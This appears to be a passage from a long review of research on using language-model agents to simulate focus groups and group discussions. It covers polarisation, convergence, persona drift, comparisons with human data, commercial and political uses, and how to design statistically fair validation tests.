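Some simulations of social influence count only how often each pair of people meets. In *Same Contacts, Different Rooms*, Gu, Cao and Zhu (2026) tested whether meeting size matters when those counts stay the same. Six small models each played groups of five people debating 14 topics. The groups met either as every possible trio, twice each, or as all five members, six times. Each pair met six times under both schedules, for a total of 60 pair contacts. The members, arguments and starting positions also stayed the same.

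Five-person meetings moved average support 1.72 percentage points towards the side that most members already favoured. The effect appeared in all six models, ranging from 0.61 to 2.85 points. Rearranging who met whom in trios also changed individual groups' results, but in no consistent direction.

This resembles group polarisation, as the meetings strengthened an existing lean. The effect is small and comes from a single response after reading the others' arguments. It might build up over several rounds, but the experiment was too short to show this. Five-person meetings raised support more reliably when the majority was in favour than they lowered it when the majority was against. In groups with one or two supporters, support fell in only eight of 12 combinations of model and group composition.

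Doubling the number of other members from two to four multiplied their total influence by only 1.16 to 1.28, whereas the version of social impact theory that raises the size of the majority to the power 0.46 predicts 1.38. Gu and colleagues also estimated how each member would respond to every other member separately and combined those estimates for each meeting. This predicted only 0.65 of the 1.72 points, so a model seems to respond to several members agreeing in the same meeting in a way that its responses to each one separately don't capture.

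The order of the calculation also matters, because the probability of supporting a proposal rises along an S-shaped curve as the arguments for it get stronger. Suppose a member is 98 per cent likely to support a proposal after the arguments in one meeting and 12 per cent likely after those in another. The correct average is 55 per cent, but averaging the strength of the arguments before converting it to a probability gives 72 per cent. This error was large for three of the models and negligible for the others, whose answers varied little from meeting to meeting.

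The format effect suggests that a simulation built from one-to-one chats, like the DEBATE replays, could understate how much a full group would converge. Researchers could also split a simulated session into trios before bringing everyone together. This is easy to do and may protect minority views a little, though nobody has shown that it makes the results more like those of human groups.

Flint et al. (2026) report in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that interaction can strengthen the biases of individual models, create new ones or reverse individual preferences, and that these effects don't grow in proportion to the number of participants. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) found that populations of models settled on universal conventions through interaction alone. This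 doesn't show that models will agree on opinions, because an opinion, unlike a convention, isn't useful because everyone shares it. It does show that checking simulated participants one at a time can miss what a group will do.

### Polite, repetitive conversations

Simulated participants also converge too much in how they talk. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (Bian, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared chats written by eight models with conversations between people. Consecutive messages in the simulated chats were more alike in meaning, the tone was more positive, and words expressing disagreement or negation were rarer. Topics raised early also dominated the conversation. In one example, a participant mentioned a park in the first message and the others kept returning to picnics and relaxing there. A simulated focus group whose first speaker mentions price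 may therefore talk mainly about price, and a researcher could mistake this for a sign that price matters most.

Bian and colleagues simulated groups of two to 32 participants with one model, Llama 3.1 8B. Messages from different participants became less alike as groups grew from two to four, then more alike as they grew further. The tone became steadily more cheerful in groups of more than five. Both trends begin at roughly the size of an ordinary focus group, so a simulation with 12 participants may be less realistic than one with four or five.

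The human conversations came from paid online workers chatting in pairs, often about their hobbies or the news. Those workers had little reason to argue, so the comparison probably doesn't exaggerate how polite the simulated conversations were, but it doesn't show how tone changes in larger human groups. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, wrote less repetitive and less positive messages than the others, and o3's tone was indistinguishable from people's on one of the two human datasets.

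### One model playing every member

Participants played by one model share the same knowledge and habits, which may be why they converge. Fadel and colleagues found that after ten rounds, participants with different occupations, such as nurses, accountants and factory workers, had come to write much the same things. A program that tried to identify a participant's occupation from its message was right 17.8 per cent of the time, barely better than the 16 per cent expected by chance.

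Telling participants to begin from an observation about their own work raised the program's accuracy to 74.2 per cent. The variance of opinions also rose on average, but discussions in which occupations became easier to recognise did not reliably retain more disagreement. Participants who sound different may therefore still agree. Participants can also come to sound alike while their opinions change much less. Berjawi et al. (2026), in *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, placed a few persistently biased participants in a neutral population and found that the wording of messages converged strongly even when ratings shifted only moderately. The variety of wording in a transcript is thus a poor measure of the variety of opinions.

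Group members played by the same model don't always converge. GPT-4o played every member of Zhu and colleagues' simulated foreign policy groups, and participants rarely reversed a position once they had stated it. In Fadel and colleagues' experiments, none of the Qwen2.5 groups ended in full consensus, compared with nine of the 36 Llama 3.1 groups and 12 of the 36 Mistral groups.

The experiments described here used one model per group, so they can't show whether mixing several models would help. The gain may be modest. Fadel and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models, which agreed on the same wrong answers far more often than chance, and the most accurate models did so most. Labelling each member with its model family might help more, since the models in Soffer and colleagues' tests gave in less to a majority from another family. But a simulated focus group presents its members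 to one another as people, and the labels would reveal that they are models.

### Drift towards the model's own opinion

A simulated participant may also drift towards what the model would write without a persona. Taubenfeld and colleagues found this in 2024 in simulated debates, where participants told to argue for a political perspective moved towards the model's own biases. Piao and colleagues tested for it by pairing participants who already agreed, which left nobody to persuade them to switch sides. Right-leaning participants still sometimes became left-leaning after one exchange, but left-leaning participants never became right-leaning.

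When participants checked their messages and opinions for consistency and rewrote them where necessary, such slips fell by 9.4 to 52.2 per cent, depending on the issue. The two camps were then about equal in size, whereas the left had been larger before. The population still split, so the drift affected which camp grew but did not cause the split.

In Fadel and colleagues' experiment, participants who read only their own texts lost 44 per cent of their variance, slightly more than half of what the groups lost on average. Almost all of their loss occurred between the first and second rounds. Participants were instructed to match the strength of their language to their position only in the first round, so dropping that instruction may have caused some of the drift.

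Drift alone can't explain the groups' behaviour. On a scale from 0 (neutral) to 1 (the strongest possible opinion), average strength started at 0.70, then fell to 0.60 for participants on their own but rose to 0.78 in groups. A small drift might still decide which side wins once discussion amplifies differences. If so, the same model should end on the same side of a topic regardless of who starts on which side. Fadel and colleagues didn't compare the outcomes with each model's own position, so this is a guess.

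### Training that rewards agreeable answers

Developers train models partly on people's choices between two or more answers. Bian and colleagues found that in two datasets of such choices, PRISM and UltraFeedback, the preferred answers were more positive in tone and closer in meaning to the prompt than the rejected ones. Training on these choices could make a model more cheerful in tone and more likely to repeat what it has just read. This evidence is only correlational, because Bian and colleagues didn't train a model with and without the data and compare the resulting discussions.

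Some evidence points against this explanation for conformity. *In Search of Machine Normativity* reports on an Asch-style test by Zhu et al. (2025, a different paper from the foreign policy experiments) in which training models to follow instructions reduced conformity. Conformity fell sharply in Gemma 2 and Llama 3 but only slightly in Mistral and Qwen2, which had conformed little beforehand. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks* (2026) cites simulated debates by Cau and colleagues in which participants moved towards agreement because they accepted arguments more readily than they rejected them. Cau and colleagues distinguish this bias from sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

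These findings are compatible with Ziaei's result that post-training halved the spread of simulated survey answers. Training may make participants' opinions more alike before they talk, and their tone friendlier, without making them give in more easily when a majority contradicts them. An experimenter could test this by running the same discussion with a model before and after each stage of training, using the same starting opinions each time.

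### Everyone reads and answers everything

In many simulations, every participant reads every message and responds in every round. In human discussions, people miss things, think about their next remark or say nothing. In Shaping Our Future, 28 per cent of participants didn't speak on an average agenda item. Asking a simulated participant to state its current belief ten times also gives it ten opportunities to change that belief.

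The number of messages participants read may explain some of Fadel and colleagues' results, but it can't explain all of them. Fully connected groups, in which everyone read everything, converged more than those in the small-world network, but the difference was no longer significant when the researchers used the participants' own stated positions. The clustered network had about as many links as the small-world one but converged nearly as much as the fully connected groups.

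Fadel and colleagues also tried three ways of changing the instructions. With role grounding, participants start from an observation about their own work. With a private anchor, each one writes a private answer as well as a public one and is told to rely more on its own view. The most elaborate method hides participants' names, merges near-identical arguments, and repeats arguments for a side that has almost disappeared. It also asks each participant for its opinion twice, with the opposing arguments in a different order. If both answers move in the same direction, the participant's opinion changes by the smaller of the two moves; otherwise it stays the same. Participants who haven't moved for two rounds also have to answer an argument for the other side.

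| Method | Final variance | Full consensus, of 108 groups | One-sided without full consensus | Average round at which variance had halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.113 | 21 | 32 | 2.8 |
| Private anchor, public answers | 0.179 | 6 | 40 | 3.9 |
| Private anchor, private answers | 0.169 | 3 | 33 | 2.9 |
| Role grounding | 0.187 | 5 | 42 | 3.6 |
| Hidden names and double answers | 0.226 | 0 | 5 | 4.0 |

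The last column leaves out groups whose variance never halved. This excludes only three groups with unchanged instructions, but 17 with hidden names and double answers, 19 for the private anchor's public answers and 24 with role grounding, so the column understates how much these methods slowed convergence. Hidden names and double answers worked best, eliminating full consensus and nearly all one-sided groups. This method also uses the rating model to decide which changes to accept, so the ratings aren't an independent check on its success. Participants reading only their own texts still kept more variance, at 0.324.

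The private answers converged at least as much as the public ones, which suggests that asking simulated participants to think privately doesn't reveal hidden disagreement. In the unmodified groups, between 62 and 69 per cent of the fall in variance seen by the tenth round had already happened by the second, so even a simulated focus group of two or three rounds could lose most of its disagreement.

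## Direct comparisons of simulated and human focus groups

Few researchers have held human and simulated focus groups on the same subject and compared them. Zhang and colleagues made an early attempt in 2024 with Focus Agent, a system that can either simulate a whole group or moderate a group of people. They used it both ways on digital well-being, which covers how people manage their screen time and how it affects them.

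Twenty-three people took part in five groups of three to six, joining by computer or virtual reality headset. The sessions lasted 51 minutes on average. Each person first recorded a one-minute introduction with details such as their age and daily screen use. The researchers used these details to set up simulated participants, who discussed the same subject.

### What "similar opinions" meant

The lead author then coded the transcripts, labelling each passage with a code for the idea it expressed and grouping the codes into themes, and the other authors reviewed the results. The human sessions produced 39 distinct codes in four themes, and the simulated sessions produced 47 in five. The extra theme was the difficulty of controlling screen time.

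Zhang and colleagues conclude that the system can generate opinions similar to people's, by which they mean that most of the human codes also appeared in the simulated sessions. "Most" could mean 20 to 38 of the 39 human codes. The human and simulated lists would share 30 per cent of all distinct codes if 20 matched, and 79 per cent if 38 did. Some codes, such as watching videos, shopping and keeping up with the news, were also very easy to match.

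The simulated sessions repeated one another more than the human ones did. The simulated groups stopped producing new codes after several sessions, while the human groups kept adding them. Running 50 simulated groups instead of five costs little, but on this evidence it would add few new ideas.

The human focus groups had problems too. One recording failed, so an observer's notes and memory replaced the transcript. The AI moderator also ran the human sessions, and participants complained that it repeated questions and interrupted them. One said the moderator tried to "demonise the technology". Using the same moderator may have steered both kinds of group towards the same topics and so increased the overlap. It may also have cut short what people wanted to say. The simulation ran on an older ChatGPT model, which the researchers chose because its simulated opinions were similar to GPT-4's at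 a twentieth of the cost.

### Five matching themes and the wrong group

Even a complete overlap of themes would be weak evidence. Suppose a town that wants to close its high street to cars holds a focus group of eight residents, then simulates the same group. The table shows how many participants in each group give each view as their main one.

| Main view | Human group | Simulated group |
|---|---|---|
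| The air will be cleaner (for) | 1 | 3 |
| Children will be safer (for) | 1 | 2 |
| It depends on better buses (undecided) | 1 | 1 |
| Traffic will move to side streets (against) | 2 | 1 |
| Shops will lose trade (against) | 3 | 1 |

All five themes appear in both groups, so the simulation scores perfectly on a comparison of themes. But five of the eight real residents oppose the plan, while five of the eight simulated ones support it. Two others side with the person worried about shops in the human group, but nobody does in the simulated one. A council that relied on the simulation would prepare to reassure one shopkeeper but face a majority opposed to the plan.

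A list of themes also doesn't show when participants change their minds. If the simulated shopkeeper says in the last round that the others have persuaded her, her worry about trade stays on the list even though nobody in the group still holds it. And because a code needs only one mention, a simulation can increase its overlap with the human group just by running longer. Language models readily produce the standard arguments on any familiar subject, so a long enough simulated transcript will cover most of what a human group says.

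*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, a systematic review, reports that studies often rely on whether the output looks plausible (face validity) or on measures only loosely tied to the process they are supposed to test. Theme overlap has the same weakness, since it measures which themes came up and not how the group behaved.

*Synthetic Founders* (2025) compared interviews with human and simulated company founders and recorded the themes that did not match. Only the humans raised the value of relationships and advocacy, or doubted radical "moonshot" ideas. The simulated founders alone warned about false positives, or about markets that resist new products because earlier ones failed. The founders were interviewed separately, and the comparison doesn't show how many participants raised each theme.

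Studies that measure agreement between synthetic and human answers often find it poor. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) compared real and synthetic answers to follow-up questions in tests of where people click on a page. The distributions of answers differed significantly on 45 per cent of the questions, and the first choices matched on only half. The synthetic answers to open questions were also less varied in meaning.

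### Comparisons with online discussions

More recent studies compare simulated discussions with Reddit threads, because these are public and plentiful. In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) took 120 Reddit posts about technology, gaming, relationships and entertainment. GPT-5.2 continued each discussion for 15 comments, first with generic participants and then with personas. Each persona included an age group, a gender, a writing style the researchers extracted from real users, and five of those users' comments as examples.

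To measure the range of ideas, a program converted each comment into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how similar each pair of comments in a thread was. A higher average means the participants made more similar points. The last column shows the share of the gap between generic participants and people that the personas closed.

| Subject | People | Generic participants | Personas | Gap closed |
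|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 0.253 | 0.595 | 0.447 | 43% |
| Gaming | 0.220 | 0.548 | 0.458 | 27% |
| Entertainment | 0.180 | 0.463 | 0.406 | 20% |
| Relationships | 0.245 | 0.560 | 0.521 | 12% |
| All | 0.225 | 0.541 | 0.458 | 26% |

Personas' comments averaged 36 words, close to the human average of 34 and far below the generic participants' 79, so length can't explain why the personas' comments were still so alike. Their tone was also still too positive, scoring 0.22 compared with 0.14 for people and 0.29 for generic participants. Choosing personas from under-represented groups most of the time changed some of the topics but left the average similarity at 0.459.

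Reddit may be too demanding a benchmark for a focus group, though, because commenters can wander off the subject while focus group members answer a moderator's questions. Chakraborty and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 221 students discussed Thanksgiving memories and traditions. In the threads without AI participants, the average similarity between the students' contributions was 0.40, much closer to the personas' 0.458 than to Reddit's 0.225. The personas may be less realistic than this suggests, since the subjects and settings differ, but the size of the shortfall depends on which human conversation the researcher chooses for comparison.

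*ThreadBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated and real threads on 12 features, including repeated wording, personal stories, politeness, disagreement and reply depth. A simulator passes on a feature if its threads do not differ significantly from real ones on either of two statistical tests. Two random samples of real threads pass about 94 per cent of the time. The two existing simulators tested passed on at most two of the 12 features in any subject area, with any of the three models used.

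Yu and colleagues' own method did much better. It copies the reply structure and comment lengths of a real thread, plans what each new comment should contribute, and then combines the best parts of up to three drafts. The headline pass rate of 58 to 100 per cent excludes GPT-4o mini, the oldest model, whose pass rate was only 17 to 42 per cent.

The method also chooses between drafts by their scores on the benchmark's own measures, which makes the test easier. The two newer models passed on about 81 per cent of the features on average with three drafts, but on just under half with one. Politeness and disagreement, which matter a great deal in a focus group, remained among the least realistic features. A company testing an unreleased product would also have no real discussion of it to copy.

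In the study, groups of human judges saw a real thread beside a simulated one and voted on which was real. They failed to identify the real thread in 59 and 61 per cent of pairs involving the older simulators, which had failed almost every statistical test. A discussion can therefore look human to most readers and still differ from human discussions in nearly every feature that researchers measure, so reading alone is not a reliable way to assess a simulated focus group.

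*To Mask or to Mirror* (2025) studied 748 people in 187 groups of four doing a survival exercise. The researchers tried generating the discussions with language models, but the conversations went in directions not seen in the human data. The researchers instead gave the models the human transcripts and asked them only to evaluate the group members.

### Simulated groups in market research

Commercial use has moved ahead of this evidence. *Leaving Insight to Digital Twins* (2026) attributes the appeal to the cost and slowness of consumer surveys and to falling response rates. Delve AI, which sells synthetic focus groups, describes a typical product in *Why Synthetic Focus Groups Are Gaining Traction in Market Research*. The customer chooses a panel and supplies a research goal and a discussion guide, and an AI moderator runs the session. The software delivers a transcript with themes, quotations,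 and points of agreement and disagreement. Delve AI presents the almost instant results as an advantage.

Customers who see a tidy list of themes are unlikely to notice the failure in the high street example. They also don't get private ratings from before and after the discussion unless they ask for them. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) notes that Esomar, a market research industry body, has issued guidance on evaluating synthetic data, which gives customers some help.

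### When a political party could use one

Political parties use focus groups to learn how voters reason and to test campaign messages. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a decision matrix for when simulated groups could do some of this work. The first criterion is the group's purpose. If a party wants to observe how people form and defend their views together, Novelli and colleagues rule out simulation even when the stakes are low, because models agree too readily, drift out of character and suppress minority views. The replays and controlled experiments support this judgement.

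If the party only wants to test messages, the answer depends on how serious a mistake would be and how strongly real data supports the simulated voters.

| What is at stake | Testing messages | Observing interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Internal brainstorming | Personas written in a prompt, or built from real voter data | Human group, with AI only assisting |
| Limited, reversible decisions, such as allocating resources | Personas built from real voter data, ideally corrected with a quick check on real people | Human group, with AI only assisting |
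| Paid advertising or voter targeting | Simulation corrected against real people, plus live groups or experiments before launch | Human group, with AI only assisting |

Novelli and colleagues illustrate the matrix with an invented campaign that has three messages. In simulated groups, message A gets the most engagement, B comes second and C gets little interest. The party then holds three live groups of swing voters, who respond most strongly to B and doubt A's credibility for different reasons than the simulated voters did. The party chooses B, though it would have chosen A from the simulations alone. It then simulates an opponent's attacks on B's cost, revises the message and tests the new version with another live group.

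The rule about observing interaction has more evidence behind it than the rules about testing. Even though message testing is a narrow comparison, the simulation has to rank the messages roughly as voters would. If simulated voters agree with real ones on the top choice only half the time, as in the click tests, a party could easily discard its best message at the first stage. The click tests asked about web pages, so the rate for campaign messages may be higher or lower.

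The matrix is also based on the assumption that more real data makes a simulation more trustworthy. The survey comparisons support this when the data are people's own answers to the same question, but detailed personal profiles helped only a little. The boundaries between levels are not entirely clear. In the invented campaign, personas built from voter data are too weak for one reversible decision but may be good enough for another at the same level of risk.

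Novelli and colleagues also warn of "results shopping", in which a faction reruns a simulation until it gives the answer the faction wants. This is much easier with simulated groups than with human ones, because rewording the participants' descriptions can be enough to change the result, as happened in the attempt to reproduce the French polarisation experiment. Novelli and colleagues recommend keeping the team that commissions a simulation separate from the one that interprets it. They also worry that parties will lose the skill of interpreting real conversations if they rarely hold any, though they accept that a party with no tradition of such research might benefit from a cheap substitute.

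In an interview for *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), Novelli says that the outliers models miss matter in politics because they can influence other people and shift opinion. In the same programme, the political communication researcher Jennifer Stromer-Galley says that political leaders influence what the public thinks about, so if they take their picture of public opinion from AI and repeat it to voters, the artificial opinion could become part of the real one.

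### What simulated groups are good for

The best argument for simulated groups is that researchers can use them to prepare human research. Zhang and colleagues suggest running them first to collect common opinions on a subject and sharpen the questions, then holding fewer human sessions to confirm the findings and look for new ideas. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) applies the same idea to behavioural experiments, using simulated participants to check whether people from different demographic groups would understand a question the same way before any real person answers it. Errors at this stage do relatively little harm because the human study still follows.

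There is also some evidence of predictive value. For simulated single respondents, *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) reports reaching about 90 per cent of human test-retest reliability across 57 product surveys. The marketing company Jasper found synthetic focus groups more predictive of market results than online surveys, according to EMARKETER's *For marketers, synthetic audiences are the new focus groups*. The article adds that good models need extensive historical data and that relying on them too much can produce stale findings. One company's experience is weak evidence, but it concerns actual sales, which most academic comparisons don't measure.

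Pre-tests with simulated participants can miss problems that occur with human ones. Before the main Focus Agent study, Zhang and colleagues tried the AI moderator on four volunteers and found that it kept repeating a question when nobody had anything to say. A simulated pre-test would probably have missed this, because the simulated participants always had something to say.

Simulated groups are better suited to generating ideas, because the ideas don't have to be typical. Focus Agent's simulated participants mentioned volunteering online, which no human participant had raised. France and Albinsson (2026), in *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models*, asked 173 students and six models for their associations with five American cities. The broad topics overlapped substantially. Prompts that encouraged creativity produced longer and more varied answers, which may help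 with brainstorming but made the models less like the students, who wrote briefly. The Wisconsin School of Business's summary of a study on Friendsgiving, a Thanksgiving meal with friends, describes the model-generated responses as deeper and more insightful than people's. That is an advantage for someone who wants ideas, but an error for someone who wants to know what customers would actually say.

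Adding AI participants to a human group may be more useful than replacing the people. In the student experiment, the AI participants looked like any others, although everyone knew that some might be present. The share of students who received no reply fell from 63 per cent without AI participants to 27 per cent with generic ones and 21 per cent with personas. The students' own contributions also became more varied, with average similarity falling from 0.40 to about 0.30. Each condition had only three threads, so the exact figures are uncertain. They also don't measure whether the AI participants moved the students' opinions, which would matter more on a divisive subject than on Thanksgiving.

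The claim that simulated groups can stand in for people who are hard to recruit has the least support. *Audience Simulation vs Focus Groups*, a page by Artificial Societies, which sells simulated audiences, recommends simulated groups where access or confidentiality makes human groups impractical, but says human groups are still valuable for observing spontaneous interaction. The confidentiality argument is reasonable, since a company may not want to show an unreleased product to strangers. But people who are hard to recruit often leave few records for training a model or checking its answers. In Ziaei's survey comparison, simulated Nigerians hardly differed from one another.

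Researchers also usually seek out such people for their experiences. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) describes a Korean study in which simulated in-depth interviews partly reproduced people's opinions but not their personal experiences. A simulated group of recent refugees could therefore give a housing charity plausible views on housing but miss what had happened to real refugees.

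## How to run a fair test against the human findings

Comparing simulated participants' ratings with people's before and after discussion can show whether the simulated participants change their minds as people do, which counting shared themes can't. But this comparison treats the human results as the standard, and there are reasons to doubt that they are a good one.

### Whether people make a good benchmark

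Many participants in the classic experiments were students, and they judged lines, bets or General de Gaulle rather than a new product or a local plan. This is a good reason not to copy the classic numbers, but newer data from a wider range of people can still provide a human benchmark. The participants that Chuang and colleagues recruited for DEBATE were 18 to 84 years old and worked in fields from finance to manufacturing. But neither DEBATE nor a Deliberative Poll is an ordinary focus group, so someone who wants to validate a simulated focus group may have to hold some real ones.

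Human results also contain errors. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) points out that many well-known behavioural findings have failed to replicate, yet few studies that compare models with people allow for this. One remedy is to split the human groups randomly into two halves and compare their average shifts. If these differ by 0.2 points, a simulation that misses the human average by 0.2 may have done as well as another sample of people would.

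There is also no single correct shift. Like-minded groups usually polarise, mixed ones often don't, and the size of the shift varies by topic. A lenient researcher could therefore find some human study that matches almost any simulated result. Replaying many human groups and comparing the averages avoids this problem. A single replay proves little, because another six people with the same starting ratings might have reached a different result.

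The hardest objection is that a focus group's distortions, such as a dominant member silencing the others, may not be worth reproducing. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that simulations should explain social patterns, not copy reality in detail. If a company only wants to know what its customers privately think, group pressure is noise, and a survey is a better benchmark than a focus group.

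The distortions matter to a council that wants to know whether objections to its plan will persist through a residents' meeting. Wu and colleagues add that training a model to be less biased can make it less useful for studying the effects of human biases. So the right benchmark depends on the simulation's purpose, and a simulation that fails the test below may still be useful for collecting ideas.

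### Models that have read the textbooks

Asch's experiments are in many textbooks, so a model that recognises one may repeat the published result. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) tested how often models could infer a simulation's purpose from its instructions. It audited 576 simulations of social behaviour from 350 papers, using six models released in 2026. The models succeeded 65.2 per cent of the time overall. The rate was about 84 per cent for conformity studies and 63 per cent for studies of polarisation and echo chambers, but only 44 per cent for group deliberation.

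An earlier pilot with older models found a rate of 50.8 per cent. The audit attributes the rise to more capable models, but the pilot covered only 39 papers, so the choice of studies may explain part of it.

One of the audit's reruns suggests that models sometimes act on their knowledge of an experiment, as well as being able to name it when asked. The original experiment told simulated participants who was friends with whom and asked them to update their own relationships. The results fitted a well-known theory of stable friendships 60.7 per cent of the time, and the models often cited the theory in their reasoning. When participants had to work out the relationships from conversation, the figure fell to 34.4 per cent. The second version also gave them less information, which could account for some of the fall.

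Ashery and colleagues reported that groups of models develop shared conventions. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the models may have recognised a familiar game and reproduced its known outcome, and that the results alone can't rule this out. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues accept that contamination is a real concern but say it doesn't prevent the study of genuine group dynamics. They point to other results from the same experiments, such as biases that arose only at the population level.

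A model won't necessarily reproduce a result that appears in its training data. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* replicated the French polarisation experiment and found no polarisation, although the original is famous. Contamination therefore casts more doubt on a simulation that passes a test with published items than on one that fails.

Madden (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, accepts memorisation when the researcher discloses it and wants only narrow predictions in a familiar area, but not when the researcher wants to generalise. Madden cites a replication of 133 published findings in which simulated participants reproduced about 76 per cent of the main effects but only 27 per cent of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. A test should therefore check whether the shift in opinion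 depends on who is in the group, which is harder to reproduce from memory than the shift itself.

### Choosing and matching the groups

The test starts with human groups whose members privately rated the question before and after discussion. DEBATE provides some, including 196 that discussed the topics left out of the training. New focus groups need not be very expensive. At the $10 an hour that Chuang and colleagues paid, 30 groups of six people meeting for 90 minutes would cost $2,700 in participant fees. Recruiters and moderators would cost extra, and focus group members often expect higher pay.

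In the replay, each simulated participant should give a private rating before the discussion as well as after it, because a participant assigned -1 may answer +1 when asked. The rest of the set-up can follow Zhu and colleagues, whose simulated groups matched real ones and whose participants each privately recorded a final decision and a reason.

The researcher has to write down the scoring rules beforehand and apply them equally to the human and simulated groups. Shao found that the human consensus rate could more than double depending on how silent members were counted, so this choice can decide the outcome. The same exclusion rules also have to apply to both. Chuang and colleagues dropped groups in which anyone left early or failed to give a relevant answer at any stage. Applying such a rule only to the human groups would mean comparing careful people with unfiltered simulations.

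### Separating discussion from repetition

Like people, a model can change its answer simply because someone asks again, as *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) notes. A fair test therefore includes people and simulated participants who give both ratings but don't talk in between. Subtracting their change from that of the groups leaves the effect of the discussion. In this invented example, the raw comparison is misleading:

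| | Change with discussion | Change without discussion | Effect of discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Simulated participants | 0.0 | -0.2 | +0.2 |

Discussion moved the simulated groups almost as far as it moved the people, but the model also drifted back towards neutral when asked again, so the groups appear not to shift at all. A researcher who saw only the first column would try to fix the discussion, when the problem was the drift.

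Another control is to hide the others' messages from simulated participants, as Shao did. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) uses a finer comparison, in which a model starts from the same first answer and then either reconsiders alone, sees the others' positions, or sees their positions and reasons. The difference between the last two conditions is roughly the effect of the arguments. The effect of the positions alone is harder to interpret, since a model may treat them as evidence or as pressure.

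### Instructions and items

The instructions should not tell participants to agree, persuade or resist. Simulations often break this rule. In one study that *The PIMMUR Principles* reran, the instructions told participants to show confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that fits existing beliefs. Removing that instruction cut the share who believed a false news story from 56 to 33 per cent. The six models in the audit classified about half of all the instructions as steering participants unnecessarily, though their agreement with human judges was only moderate.

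Items should be unpublished, or reworded if they come from a published study. The human groups need to discuss the new wording too, or the researcher won't know whether a gap between the human and simulated results comes from the model or the wording. Before the test, the researcher can show the model the full instructions, ask what the study is about, and replace any item whose purpose the model identifies.

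Hullman and colleagues describe other ways to limit contamination. Researchers can use a model with public training data, or human data collected after the model's training ended. They can also list every topic and type of group they care about and test a random sample from the list. The measured accuracy then applies to the whole list, even if the model has memorised some of it, but not to anything outside it.

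The researcher should also choose several wordings of the personas and at least two models in advance, and report the results for every combination. Madden also asks researchers to publish the prompts, model versions, settings and random seeds so that others can rerun the test. Each group needs a fresh session, since one group's conclusions may otherwise influence the model's output for the next.

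### Counting groups instead of people

Thirty groups of six contain 180 people but not 180 independent results, because members influence one another. If the people in a group are alike to a degree ρ, from 0 (no more alike than strangers) to 1 (identical), the sample is worth:

Effective number of people = all people ÷ (1 + (group size − 1) × ρ)

If ρ, the correlation within groups, is 0.2, the 180 people provide as much information as 90 independent people. If ρ is 1, they provide only as much as 30, the number of groups. Simulated groups can come close to that limit. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) estimates that three models that debate end up with roughly one independent opinion between them. It is safest to calculate each measure once per group and compare the group results.

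Suppose human groups shift by +0.4 on average, on a scale from -3 to +3, and the shift varies between groups with an SD of 0.8. Simulated groups shift by 0.0 with an SD of 0.3. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance from one study to the next, is:

Standard error = √(0.8² ÷ human groups + 0.3² ÷ simulated groups)

| Groups on each side | Standard error | 95% interval for the difference of 0.4 | Chance of detecting it |
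|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.38 | -0.6 to 1.4 | about 14% |
| 30 | 0.16 | 0.1 to 0.7 | about 70% |

With five groups a side, the interval includes zero and the result is almost uninformative. The difference is detectable with 30 groups a side, but a researcher would need about 38 for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

Running more simulations barely reduces the standard error. With five human groups and 1,000 simulated ones, it is still 0.36, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the human groups. Starting the simulated groups with the same opinions as the human groups helps if the simulation predicts which groups will shift most, since part of the variation then cancels out. So far, models have predicted this poorly.

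The example contains a second failure, which is easier to detect. The variance between human groups is about seven times that between simulated groups. A standard test with 30 groups of each kind would flag any variance ratio above about 2.1. With five of each, the ratio would have to exceed 9.6, so the test could miss even this difference.

### How close is close enough

Failing to find a difference does not show a match, so the five-group study does not count as a success. To show a match, the researcher has to set a margin in advance and show that the difference lies inside it. This is called an equivalence test, and it usually requires the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference to fit within the margin.

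Showing that a simulation matches human groups takes far more groups than finding a fault in it. With a margin of 0.3, a perfect simulation, whose groups shift as people do and vary as much, would need about 120 groups a side for an 80 per cent chance of passing. With unlimited simulated groups, about 60 human groups would be enough. This margin is generous, because a simulation that never shifted would still be within 0.3 of the French students' shift of +0.28 on De Gaulle. Halving that shift to get a margin of 0.14 raises the requirement to about 560 groups a side. Of the human datasets described here, only DEBATE and the pooled Deliberative Polls approach that scale.

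A sample can easily be too small to show a close match. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) works through an example with 100 people and 123 simulated answers per condition, and reports that they match within 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the variances it gives, the standard error for one condition would be about 0.028, which is larger than the 0.02 margin, so no result could have passed a test for a match that close.

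Mean shift, spread, full consensus and minority survival each need their own limit, and a good score on one shouldn't make up for a bad score on another. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) found that realistic-looking answers are a weak guide to whether a simulation gets the difference between two conditions right. A simulated group could likewise start and end with a plausible spread of opinion but shift in the wrong direction in response to the discussion.

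### Published validation schemes

Existing schemes for testing simulations mostly concern individuals, but parts of them also apply to groups. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025) propose three cheap checks to run before a large human study. They tested models from 2023 and 2024 on predicting how harmful men and women would find various claims.

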